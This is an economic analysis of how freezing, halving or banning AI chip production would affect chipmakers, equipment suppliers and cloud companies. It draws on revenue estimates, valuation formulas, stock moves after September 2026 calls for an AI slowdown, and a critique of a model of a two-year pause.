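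TSMC's shareholders could receive more cash for a few years while its profits were falling, because the company would no longer be paying for growth. In the second quarter, its operations generated NT$783 billion (New Taiwan dollars) and it spent NT$496 billion on capital expenditure, which left NT$287 billion (TSMC, 2026). On the assumptions in the table, a halving would have reduced the cash from operations by about NT$165 billion. If TSMC had also halved its capital expenditure, it would have had about NT$370 billion left.

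### Could other chips fill TSMC's factories?

Phone and PC chips could replace much of the business TSMC would lose if AI chip production were halved, but probably not if it were banned. TSMC's other customers would have to buy 21 percent more to replace half of its AI business and 43 percent more to replace all of it. If smartphone chips alone had to make up the loss, their sales would have to grow by 71 percent after a halving and 143 percent after a ban. That seems out of reach, because a cap on AI chips wouldn't make people buy that many more phones.

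An increase of 21 percent looks possible within a couple of years. TSMC can't meet current demand for its advanced processes. It expects demand from phones as well as AI chips to help double output of its newest, the 2-nanometer process, in 2027. According to *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, high memory prices have also held back sales of consumer PCs. If a cap made memory cheaper, PC sales could recover and give TSMC more processors to make.

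The replacement chips wouldn't use all of TSMC's equipment. Its most advanced packaging lines exist largely to join big processors to stacks of HBM, and phone chips don't need that kind of packaging. TSMC could also earn less per wafer if it had to offer discounts to fill its lines.

### ASML and the fall in equipment orders

A freeze that leaves TSMC's sales unchanged could still eliminate most orders for new machines. Suppose that factories need 100 machines to make this year's AI chips, that output grows by 30 percent a year, and that 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. Chipmakers then order 35 machines, 30 for growth and 5 as replacements. Under a freeze they need only the 5 replacements, so orders fall by 86 percent. The economist John Maurice Clark described this effect in 1917.

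Halving AI chip production would leave factories with twice as many machines as they needed for it. If 5 percent of the remaining machines wore out each year, the factories wouldn't have to replace any for more than 13 years. Under a ban, they would never order another machine for AI chips.

A cap would also affect equipment makers before anyone else, because TSMC orders machines long before it sells the chips made with them. If a government announced in 2027 that a freeze would begin in 2029, TSMC could expect two more years of growing sales, but it would have to reconsider its orders from ASML immediately.

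In practice, ASML's total sales would fall by much less than 86 percent. Of its €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, €3.3 billion, or 28 percent, came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). Chipmakers would keep paying for maintenance under a freeze, but they would have less reason to buy upgrades that raise output, which have been selling especially well.

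Many of the new machines aren't for AI chips either. ASML does not publish a split, but on the estimate above, AI chips accounted for nearly half of TSMC's revenue growth over the past year. The share is probably lower among ASML's other customers, which include makers of ordinary memory and older kinds of chips. If AI chips account for 40 percent of machine sales, a freeze would reduce ASML's total sales by 86 percent of 40 percent of 72 percent, or about 25 percent. The fall would be 15 percent if the AI share were 25 percent, and 37 percent if it were 60 percent.

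The queue for ASML's machines would reduce its losses in the first year. ASML expected demand to exceed its planned production capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), so other chipmakers might take some of the machines that TSMC no longer wanted. Under a freeze on the number of chips, chip designers would also keep moving to finer manufacturing processes, some of which need more machines to make the same number of chips.

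A halving or a ban could hurt ASML much more than AI's share of its sales suggests, because TSMC could use its idle AI lines to make other chips instead of buying new machines. Suppose AI chips occupy 30 percent of TSMC's capacity, demand for other chips grows by 15 percent a year, and 5 percent of the machines wear out annually. TSMC would then need no new machines for about a year after a halving, or almost two years after a ban.

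If memory makers did the same, ASML could lose nearly all orders from its advanced customers for a year. If those customers account for three-quarters of its machine sales, ASML would lose more than half of its revenue, even with no restriction on chips for phones or PCs.

ASML is preparing to expand. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, it had planned to raise its production capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028, and customers wanted more. Some are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. A cap would leave ASML and its suppliers with new workshops and trained staff but far fewer machines to build.

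### SK Hynix: HBM and ordinary memory

SK Hynix's revenue rose 328 percent from a year earlier to 104.6 trillion won, about $79 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin reached 80 percent (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Most of the recent growth seems to have come from higher prices for ordinary memory, not from HBM, which people often think the company depends on.

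By a rough calculation, HBM makes up about 15 percent of SK Hynix's revenue, though the true share could easily be 10 or 20 percent. In late 2024 the company said HBM made up a little over 40 percent of its DRAM sales. If the share was similar a year ago, when DRAM supplied about three-quarters of its revenue, HBM brought in around 7.5 trillion won a quarter. Worldwide HBM revenue has nearly doubled since then. If SK Hynix's HBM sales grew at the same rate, they are now about 15 trillion won a quarter, or $47 billion a year.

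HBM and ordinary DRAM are made from similar wafers on many of the same machines. To make HBM, a factory also drills thousands of tiny vertical connections through each chip, grinds the chips thin and stacks them. SK Hynix could therefore move most of its wafer production from HBM to ordinary DRAM, probably within months, but much of its stacking equipment would sit idle. Its M15X factory in Cheongju, South Korea, would need the largest change. SK Hynix plans to bring M15X to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4, the newest generation of HBM (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*).

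At today's prices, switching from HBM to ordinary DRAM might even increase SK Hynix's revenue. If HBM takes a quarter of its DRAM wafers and flash memory brings in a fifth of its revenue, ordinary DRAM would bring in over 40 percent more revenue per wafer than HBM. SK Hynix keeps making HBM partly because it has promised supplies to customers and partly because it doesn't expect ordinary memory to stay so expensive.

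Memory prices would fall if every memory maker switched from HBM to ordinary DRAM at once. Assuming the same wafer shares, moving half of HBM production would add about a sixth to the supply of ordinary DRAM, and moving all of it would add a third. An 18 percent fall in the price of SK Hynix's other products would reduce its revenue as much as losing HBM entirely. A fall of that size wouldn't be surprising after a year in which memory prices rose several times over. A cap could also reduce demand for ordinary memory, since AI servers contain a lot of it.

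SK Hynix has some protection from long-term contracts with 14 large customers, which cover more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually last five years and keep prices within an agreed range, according to *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). It is unclear whether cloud companies would honor them after a ban on AI chips. SK Hynix could survive a long dispute, because its cash exceeded its debts by 98.7 trillion won (about $74 billion) at the end of September.

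### Samsung, Micron and Broadcom

Like SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could lose more from a fall in ordinary memory prices than from the loss of HBM sales. Samsung also sells phones, televisions and displays, and its phone business would benefit from cheaper memory. Micron has no comparable business to offset its losses. In the quarter to August 2025, HBM brought in nearly $2 billion of Micron's roughly $11.3 billion in revenue.

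Broadcom, which works on AI chips for Google and other companies, is in a position closer to Nvidia's but depends less on AI. In the fiscal year that ended in November 2025, AI products brought in about $20 billion of its $64 billion in revenue, and that share was growing quickly. Broadcom also has a large software business that a cap wouldn't affect.

### Yearly revenue at risk

The last table multiplies each firm's latest quarterly sales by four to get today's annual sales. The first figure in each pair is the loss relative to those sales, and the second is the loss relative to next year's expected sales. Both assume that prices stay constant and that firms don't use the idle production lines to make other products.

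The forecast for Nvidia uses the company's own growth rate of 75 percent. TSMC said in January 2026 that it expected AI chip revenue to grow by more than 50 percent a year until 2029, and the table uses 55 percent. For ASML, the table uses the planned 30 percent increase in production capacity and assumes that AI chips account for a fifth of service income. SK Hynix expects higher sales in 2027 but has given no figure, so the table applies Nvidia's 75 percent to HBM.

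| Firm | Total yearly sales | Part that depends on AI chips | Freeze | Halving | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $463bn | $430bn | $0 / $260bn | $215bn / $475bn | $430bn / $690bn |
| TSMC | $187bn | $56bn | $0 / $31bn | $28bn / $59bn | $56bn / $87bn |
| ASML | €47bn | €16bn | €11bn / €16bn | €15bn / €20bn | €16bn / €21bn |
| SK Hynix | $315bn | $47bn | $0 / $35bn | $24bn / $59bn | $47bn / $82bn |

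Nvidia's losses include money it would have paid to TSMC and SK Hynix, so the rows don't add up to an industry total. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable because it publishes its data-center revenue. The figures for the other three depend on estimates of AI's share of their revenue. An error of ten percentage points in TSMC's share would change its estimated loss under a ban by about $19 billion a year.

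Compared with today's sales, a freeze would cause losses only for ASML. The estimates of zero loss for the other three firms depend on how the treaty defines "present level". Nvidia is growing so fast that its average quarterly sales this fiscal year are 18 percent below what it expects in the final quarter. If the treaty froze output at the year's average, Nvidia would have to cut production by almost a fifth on the day it took effect.

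## What do past market reactions say about the loss of company value?

A freeze that did not reduce this year's sales at Nvidia, TSMC or SK Hynix could still cut their share prices by more than half, because investors expect a fast-growing company to make most of its profits many years from now.

### How value can fall while sales hold steady

The simplest valuation formula in finance textbooks is:

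price = next year's earnings / (required return − growth)

The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for holding the share, and growth is the rate at which they expect earnings to rise forever. Suppose a company will earn $100 next year and investors require 10 percent. If they expect growth of 6 percent, the company is worth $100 / (0.10 − 0.06), or $2,500. If they come to expect only 2 percent, its value halves to $100 / (0.10 − 0.02), or $1,250, even though next year's earnings are still $100.

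The table applies the formula to caps, assuming that chip prices stay constant and profits move in line with output.

| What investors expect | Value of the company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of $100, growing 6 percent a year | $2,500 | |
| Growth slows to 2 percent | $1,250 | −50% |
| Permanent freeze: growth stops | $1,000 | −60% |
| Permanent halving: earnings drop to $50 and stay there | $500 | −80% |
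| Two-year ban, then a return to the old path | $2,321 | −7% |

A permanent freeze would cost shareholders about eight times as much as a two-year total ban, provided the company survived the ban and then recovered fully.

The formula works only when growth is below the required return, so it can't be used for Nvidia's planned growth of 75 percent. Analysts forecast each year of fast growth separately and use the formula for the slower growth they expect afterwards. The formula also exaggerates the damage to a company like TSMC, which could pay its shareholders the cash it no longer spent on new factories. If a freeze raised chip prices, Nvidia's earnings might keep growing even if its output did not.

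ASML's shares fell 16 percent in one day in October 2024, even though the quarterly sales it reported, €7.5 billion, were higher than it had forecast. New orders were about half of what analysts expected, and the company lowered the top of its 2025 sales forecast from €40 billion to €35 billion.

### September 14, 2026

The closest thing to a test of how investors would respond to a cap came in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in the development of more capable AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk soon agreed. Stock exchanges reopened on Monday the 14th.

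The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 5.86 percent (金融界, *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？*, 2026). Nvidia fell 3.4 percent, and Japan's SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent (Choe, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, 2026). In Seoul, SK Hynix fell 6.35 percent and Samsung 4.05 percent (Lee, *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns*, 2026). ASML fell 6 percent in Europe, while TSMC fell only 1.2 percent (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026).

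Shares in some of the largest buyers of AI chips rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by late morning in New York, Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, as investors considered how much these companies could save by building fewer data centers. Amazon was down about 1.6 percent. The S&P 500 sector that contains Alphabet and Meta closed 2.79 percent higher (*U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, Xinhua, 2026), so their gains probably lasted through the day.

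Several software companies rose even more, including Autodesk (7.8 percent), Intuit (5.5 percent) and Adobe (5.3 percent). They had fallen earlier because of fears that AI products would take their customers. Some of the value that chip companies lost that day therefore went to shareholders elsewhere. The S&P 500 fell by only 0.5 percent, and more of its members rose than fell.

### Oil, bonds and the Federal Reserve

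Investors had other bad news that Monday. Fighting in the Middle East had closed an important Saudi pipeline, and Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel. The yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday.

Higher interest rates hurt fast-growing companies most. In the formula, raising the required return from 10 to 11 percent reduces the value of a company growing at 6 percent by 20 percent, and the value of a company growing at 2 percent by 11 percent. A jump in bond yields could therefore make chip shares fall further than other shares, much as fear of an AI slowdown could.

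For American shares, though, these pressures were fairly weak by the end of the day. Brent closed only 1 percent higher, and the 10-year yield rose from 4.96 percent on Friday to 4.98 percent. In the formula, adding 0.02 percentage points to the required return lowers the value of a company growing at 6 percent by about half a percent. Most of the fall in the chip index therefore needs another explanation, and the call for a slowdown is the obvious one.

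The Korean figures are harder to interpret because Korean investors had to respond to Amodei's essay and US inflation news in the same session. *코스피 '6700선' 붕괴⋯AI 속도조절론·美 금리 '겹악재'* (성, 2026) reported that the inflation data had raised the expected chance of a September rate increase from about 60 to 87 percent. The data came out on Friday morning in Washington, when American investors could respond the same day but the Seoul exchange had already closed for the weekend.

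SoftBank had a separate problem because Altman had also said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which delayed when SoftBank could cash out its stake.

### The following weeks

Chip shares recovered quickly at first. The Federal Reserve raised rates on September 16 as expected, and the next day Nvidia rose 2.54 percent, SK Hynix 3.9 percent and AMD 6.36 percent. 吳 (2026), in *聯準會升息不確定性消退 美股大漲科技股領風騷*, attributed the rebound to relief about interest rates and cheaper oil. Jensen Huang had also forecast that Nvidia's chip sales would double the following year.

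The chip index stood at roughly 11,800 before Amodei's essay, judging from an intraday reading from Monday in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026). By October 9 it was above 12,500. It then lost more than 11 percent in a week and returned to about its September 14 close, as figures in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) imply. This time investors were worried about funding, after Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, warned that a lack of capital might hold back AI construction more than shortages of chips or electricity (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026)).

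The recovery makes the September fall a poor measure of any lasting loss. It doesn't prove that investors had stopped fearing a slowdown, because good news about chip sales could have pushed share prices up even if investors thought a slowdown was just as likely as before.

Larger falls came later in the autumn without any new proposal to limit AI. On November 6, SK Hynix shares fell more than 10 percent in morning trading on fears that AI spending was near its peak (Park (2026), in *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix*). On November 25, SK Hynix closed 11.05 percent lower and Samsung lost 9.87 percent. By then, South Korea's main share index was 30 percent below its September 14 close. Investment banks expected rising supply to push memory prices down by 2028, and investors also feared new American tariffs (Park (2026), in *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff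 concerns weigh*).

SK Hynix had also fallen 10.37 percent on August 6, more than a month before Amodei's call for a slowdown (Jun (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles 4.6% as chip stocks falter*). A 6 percent fall is not unusual for a share this volatile, and some of it may have had nothing to do with the call.

### From a day's fall to the cost of a cap

Suppose a company is worth V without a cap and loses a fraction L of that value with one. If investors think a cap has probability p, they value the company at V × (1 − pL). When p rises from near zero by Δp, the share price falls by the fraction Δp × L. Dividing that fall by Δp therefore gives L, the loss investors expect from an actual cap. If news makes a cap 10 percentage points more likely and the share price drops 6 percent, investors expect a cap to destroy 6 / 0.10, or 60 percent, of the company's value.

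The implied loss depends on how much the probability rose. If it rose by 20 points, the same fall implies a loss of only 30 percent. If it rose by 6 points, the implied loss is 100 percent. Shareholders can't lose more than that, so a smaller rise couldn't explain the whole fall.

The next table shows this calculation for September 14, assuming that a slowdown became 10 percentage points more likely and that nothing else moved prices.

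| Shares | Change on September 14 | Implied loss if the slowdown came |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index | −5.86% | 59% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | 34% |
| TSMC | −1.2% | 12% |
| ASML | −6% | 60% |
| SK Hynix | −6.35% | 64% |
| Samsung | −4.05% | 41% |
| SoftBank | −10.7% | 107% |

SoftBank's result is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Either the probability rose by more than 10 percentage points or, more likely, the delay to OpenAI's share sale explains part of the fall.

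Nobody can look up the true rise in probability, because no traded contract pays out if governments limit chip production. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has bet on several related questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, including whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on January 1, 2028, but none of them mentions chip production. Option prices can show how much investors will pay to insure against a 50 percent fall in Nvidia's shares, but not whether they fear a treaty, a recession or a better chip from Google.

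"Slowdown" could also mean several things. AI companies might release models less often, stop increasing the size of their training runs or cut spending on data centers, and 金融界 pointed out that these would affect chip orders very differently. Analysts at Bernstein told clients that a slowdown was not a pause and that demand for AI chips came mostly from running existing models, according to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson doubted that any slowdown was under way, since no lab had announced a halt to training. President Trump rejected the idea on the same Monday, which would have made a government limit seem less likely, so share prices reflected both Amodei's call and Trump's answer.

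Comparing companies partly avoids this problem, because if the same event threatened all of them, its probability cancels out when one fall is divided by another. ASML's American shares fell by more than 7 percent, and those of Lam Research, which makes machines for etching chips, fell by more than 8 percent. Both falls were at least twice Nvidia's. That fits the earlier calculation that a halt to growth would eliminate most orders for new machines while leaving chip sales intact. The comparison is probably the most useful evidence from September 14 about who would lose most, though it isn't conclusive, because equipment shares often swing more than Nvidia's.

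### Earlier shocks to chip shares

In January 2025, investors thought for a few days that AI companies might need far fewer chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and it said the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $590 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The shares rose almost 9 percent the next day.

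The fear behind the sell-off turned out to be wrong. Nvidia's revenue grew 65 percent over the following year, and its shares had passed their old level by June. An estimate of Nvidia's losses from cheaper AI based on the January 27 fall would have been very large, but those losses never came. The episode also resembles a training pause more than a production cap, because the threat was to demand for chips.

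The next shock came in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia warned that it would have to write off up to $5.5 billion for chips and parts it could no longer use. Its shares fell 6.9 percent the next day, a loss of about $190 billion. Fears of a trade war also pushed the Nasdaq index down 3.1 percent that day. Subtracting a fall of that size from Nvidia's leaves a loss of about $105 billion, or 19 times the write-off.

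Investors may have had good reason to cut Nvidia's value by more than the write-off. The write-off covered only what Nvidia had already made or ordered, while the share price also reflected the profits investors had hoped for from China in later years. Nvidia had sold about $17 billion of products there in its previous fiscal year. A government that compensated a chip company only for its unusable inventory would leave most of its shareholders' loss uncovered.

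Nvidia's value nearly doubled over the following six months. Because of the chip shortage, Nvidia had plenty of other buyers, so losing Chinese customers did little harm to its total sales. Other buyers could not make up for a worldwide production cap in the same way, because the cap would limit how many chips Nvidia had to sell.

Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues studied many such restrictions together in 2024. They looked at American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls, and compared the companies' share prices with what ordinary market movements would predict. In the 20 days after a control began, the average supplier lost about 2.5 percent of its market value, or $857 million, and all the suppliers together lost $130 billion. The suppliers also became less profitable and employed fewer people, and Crosignani and colleagues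 found no evidence that they replaced their Chinese customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries.

Their method has an advantage over the September calculation. The government had actually imposed these controls, so nobody needs to guess how much their probability had risen. However, investors who saw a control coming would have sold earlier, making the measured loss too small. Each control also took away only some of a supplier's customers, so the 2.5 percent figure is little help in estimating the effect of a rule that would apply to every AI chip in the world.

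Shareholders can lose more from a threatened rule that never takes effect than from one that does. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the United States was considering a rule to restrict ASML's sales to China. ASML's shares fell 11 percent in Amsterdam that day, even though the company had just announced more orders than analysts expected. When the United States published its new controls that December, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands.

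### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, McCluskey published a model of how a pause in AI development would affect share prices, partly to decide whether to sell AI shares. In the main scenario, governments conclude in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency restricts large data centers for two years from the start of 2028, slowing AI progress by a factor of five. Companies cut spending on training by 90 percent. Some of the freed computing power goes to running existing models, because running them has become cheaper.

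| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier AI labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

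McCluskey expects investors to overreact at first, partly because those who bought with borrowed money would have to sell. Companies outside AI would therefore recover almost completely within a year. The semiconductor companies would lose $4.5 trillion at first and still be down $4 trillion a year later.

These losses are measured against very high expectations. McCluskey assumes that investors in 2028 would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040, and that the revenue of the fast-growing part of the AI industry would reach $200 trillion that year, more than the world's present GDP. After the pause, AI would improve at half the speed it would reach without regulation. Interest rates would be about 7 percent in 2029 instead of 11 percent. The lower rates support share prices, because the formula depends on the gap between the required return and growth. If both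 fell by four points, the price wouldn't change.

McCluskey tested how much the results depend on six assumptions, changing one at a time:

| Assumption | Values tested | S&P 500 | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | Low to high | −22.5% to −31.8% | −26.8% to −40.4% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs | 25% to 80% | −22.2% to −31.2% | −26.3% to −38.9% |
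| Speed of progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | −24.5% to −30.3% | −29.5% to −37.7% |
| Yearly growth in available computing power | 40% to 80% | −24.1% to −30.8% | −29% to −38.4% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | −27.5% to −29.6% | −33.7% to −36.7% |
| Easy uses of AI still to come | Few to many | −27.1% to −28.4% | −33.2% to −34.9% |

The S&P 500 falls 18.9 percent when the first two assumptions are both set to their low values and 35.9 percent when both are set to their high values. McCluskey gives no range for semiconductor companies, so the 56 percent estimate may look more precise than it is.

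### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

A pause four times as long lowers the S&P 500 by only another 2 points because, in the model, a pause slows AI revenue growth mainly in its first year. With a pause, revenue falls 2 percent in 2028 instead of growing 63 percent. It then grows 33 percent in 2029, with the pause still in force, and 38 percent in 2030, after the pause has ended. An extra year of pause therefore replaces a year of 38 percent growth with one of 33 percent, which makes all later revenue only about 3 percent lower.

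Nearly all of the lost revenue in the model comes after the pause. Between 2028 and 2040, the industry loses $543 trillion in revenue compared with the path without a pause, but only $1.8 trillion of that falls in 2028 and 2029. If AI companies returned to their old path in 2030, as the company did in the last row of this section's first table, they would avoid the other 99.7 percent of the loss. If they grew at the unregulated rate from 2030 but never caught up to that path, they would lose about $326 trillion, or 60 percent of the total.

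The crucial assumption is whether the industry catches up. During a training pause, factories could keep making chips if there were buyers, and AI companies could start again with a larger stock of hardware. A production cap would leave AI companies with fewer chips when it ended, and catching up would be slow because new factories take years to build. The length of a cap would probably matter more, then, than the length of McCluskey's pause.

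### The $840 trillion figure

McCluskey's summary also lists an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $840 trillion, alongside a $20 trillion loss for the S&P 500. The $840 trillion figure can't be right, because it is about 23 times the $37 trillion that the four AI groups are worth before the pause.

The error probably comes from applying a sales multiple to 13 years of revenue. In the model, the lost revenue over those years has a present value (its worth today) of $112 trillion, and multiplying that by 7.5 gives $840 trillion. Investors do sometimes value a company at a multiple of its sales, but they use a single year's sales because the multiple already accounts for the years that follow. Multiplying a 13-year total therefore counts future revenue twice.

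Even $112 trillion far overstates what shareholders would lose. It is revenue, most of which would pay for chips, electricity and staff. And shareholders can lose only the future profits that today's share prices already include. If hardly anyone expects AI companies to earn $200 trillion in 2040, a pause that prevented it would hardly affect their share prices. The $20 trillion figure is the appropriate measure, and about $16 trillion of it falls on the AI groups.

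### Comparing the model with September 14

If a pause would cost semiconductor companies 56 percent of their value, the 5.86 percent fall in the chip index on September 14 implies that a pause had become about 10 percentage points more likely. That increase sounds reasonable, but it should also have lowered hyperscalers' value by about 3.5 percent, yet Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The S&P 500 should have lost almost 3 percent, six times as much as it did. Investors may have had a much milder slowdown in mind than McCluskey's. They may also have disagreed with McCluskey about whether a pause would hurt the companies that buy the chips.

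Neither the model nor the September sell-off concerns a production cap. A cap without a pause would make computing power more expensive, whereas it becomes cheaper in McCluskey's scenario. Nvidia's shares could therefore rise if the company held the production permits. ASML's shares would probably fall under either a cap or a pause.

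## Would cloud companies gain or lose, and which data centers would be stranded?

Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose on September 14 because investors thought a slowdown would let the companies spend less. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that these three and Amazon made capital expenditures of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. They have given no totals for 2027 but say they will spend considerably more, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the four companies and Oracle will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, up from $381 billion in 2025.

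Alphabet spends about 65 percent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centers. AI chips must account for less than 65 percent, because that share also covers networking equipment, ordinary processors and memory. The other companies don't publish a comparable split.

This spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Over the past twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure) was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

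### Luria's argument

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted in September that any slowdown was under way, but he expects cloud companies to do well if one comes. He told Roytburg that if AI stops improving quickly, they will "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." Customers would keep paying for the existing capacity, so revenue could keep rising while capital spending fell.

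Alphabet's latest quarter shows how large the effect could be. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of the cash its operations generated, and sold stock and notes to raise money, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The table applies the 65/35 split to all of that spending, counts all server spending as spending on chips, and assumes cash from operations stays the same.

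| Alphabet, one quarter | Servers | Data centers | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $33.4bn | $18.0bn | −$9.1bn |
| Halving, no pause, chip price doubles | $33.4bn | $9.0bn | −$0.1bn |
| Halving, with a pause that removes half of demand | $16.7bn | $9.0bn | +$16.6bn |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | +$42.3bn |

Luria's argument is therefore much stronger for a training pause than for a production cap. Under a cap alone, Alphabet would still want chips and would have to outbid Microsoft for them. It would save money on buildings, but its chip bill might not fall. Under a ban, it would have no chips to buy, so its cash flow would look very strong until its existing chips wore out.

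Profit would improve more slowly than cash. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over six years, so spending $60 billion less on servers this year adds $60 billion to this year's cash but only about $10 billion a year to profit.

Luria compared the effect to Amazon's pullback in warehouse construction after the pandemic. Amazon's free cash flow rose from minus $11.6 billion in 2022 to $36.8 billion in 2023. Lower capital expenditure accounted for only about $10 billion of that $48 billion increase. The rest came from operations, as Amazon filled its warehouses and cut other costs. To match Amazon's increase, a cloud company would need a similar improvement in operations, but its data centers are already full.

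Dan Ives, another technology analyst, expects spending to continue. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and Chinese companies wouldn't slow down at all. This is a good objection to a voluntary slowdown by two labs but a weaker one to a cap on every chipmaker, because Meta could then buy more chips to catch up only if another company bought fewer.

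### The growth they would give up

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the most obvious reason to dislike a cap. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter, to an annual rate of $184 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of about 40 percent in each of the next two years, which would bring AWS's annual sales to about $360 billion. At AWS's second-quarter operating margin of 39 percent, the additional sales would produce almost $70 billion a year in operating profit.

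AWS wouldn't lose all of this under a freeze, because its stock of chips would keep growing and it could charge more for them. But AWS couldn't keep growing at 40 percent for long without many more chips. Jassy said Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast.

Investors already seem unsure whether such growth is worth its cost. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. It also reports that Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent after its results, while those of Microsoft, which spent less than analysts had expected, rose about 4 percent. These moves support Luria's view only weakly, because Alphabet and Amazon had also missed revenue and earnings forecasts, and Microsoft had beaten them.

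Cloud companies have already sold much of their future capacity. Microsoft had a $677 billion backlog of signed contracts (Scott, 2026, *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*). Alphabet reported $568 billion and Amazon told investors that AWS had $578 billion, which brings the total to about $1.8 trillion. A cap would delay some of this revenue and eliminate some of it, but the companies would also avoid some of the cost of fulfilling the contracts, so their lost profit would be far smaller than $1.8 trillion.

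Microsoft could lose money on its backlog if it promised computing power at fixed 2026 prices and then had to buy chips at twice the cost. If the cap excused it from delivering, it could sell its scarce capacity to someone else for more. Microsoft already has to choose who gets its chips. It supplies its own Copilot assistant before customers of its Azure cloud, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

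### What happens to the AI labs' promises

The backlog depends heavily on a few AI labs that have promised to spend money they don't yet have. Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* lists OpenAI's agreements to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from AWS and $22 billion from CoreWeave. Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that, in early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it took in until 2030, and Anthropic expected its first small profit no sooner than 2029. Both labs' sales have since grown quickly, so these dates may already be too pessimistic.

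Investors have covered the labs' losses because they expect more computing power to produce better models and much higher sales. A production cap would weaken that expectation. A lab without long-term contracts would have to pay more for computing power or do with less. OpenAI might do better than most, because it could keep the capacity it had ordered at the old prices.

A training pause would cut the labs' costs, since they would no longer have to pay to train ever larger models, and could make some of them profitable sooner. But investors who had bought in expecting much more capable AI would still lose a lot of money, and labs that couldn't raise more from them might default on their cloud contracts. Microsoft would then lose money both as a cloud provider and as the owner of about a quarter of OpenAI.

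### Bills they can't cancel

Cloud companies can't easily stop building, because they have signed contracts for years of future spending. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单”* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, with about $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Some of these commitments are unrelated to AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for media content.

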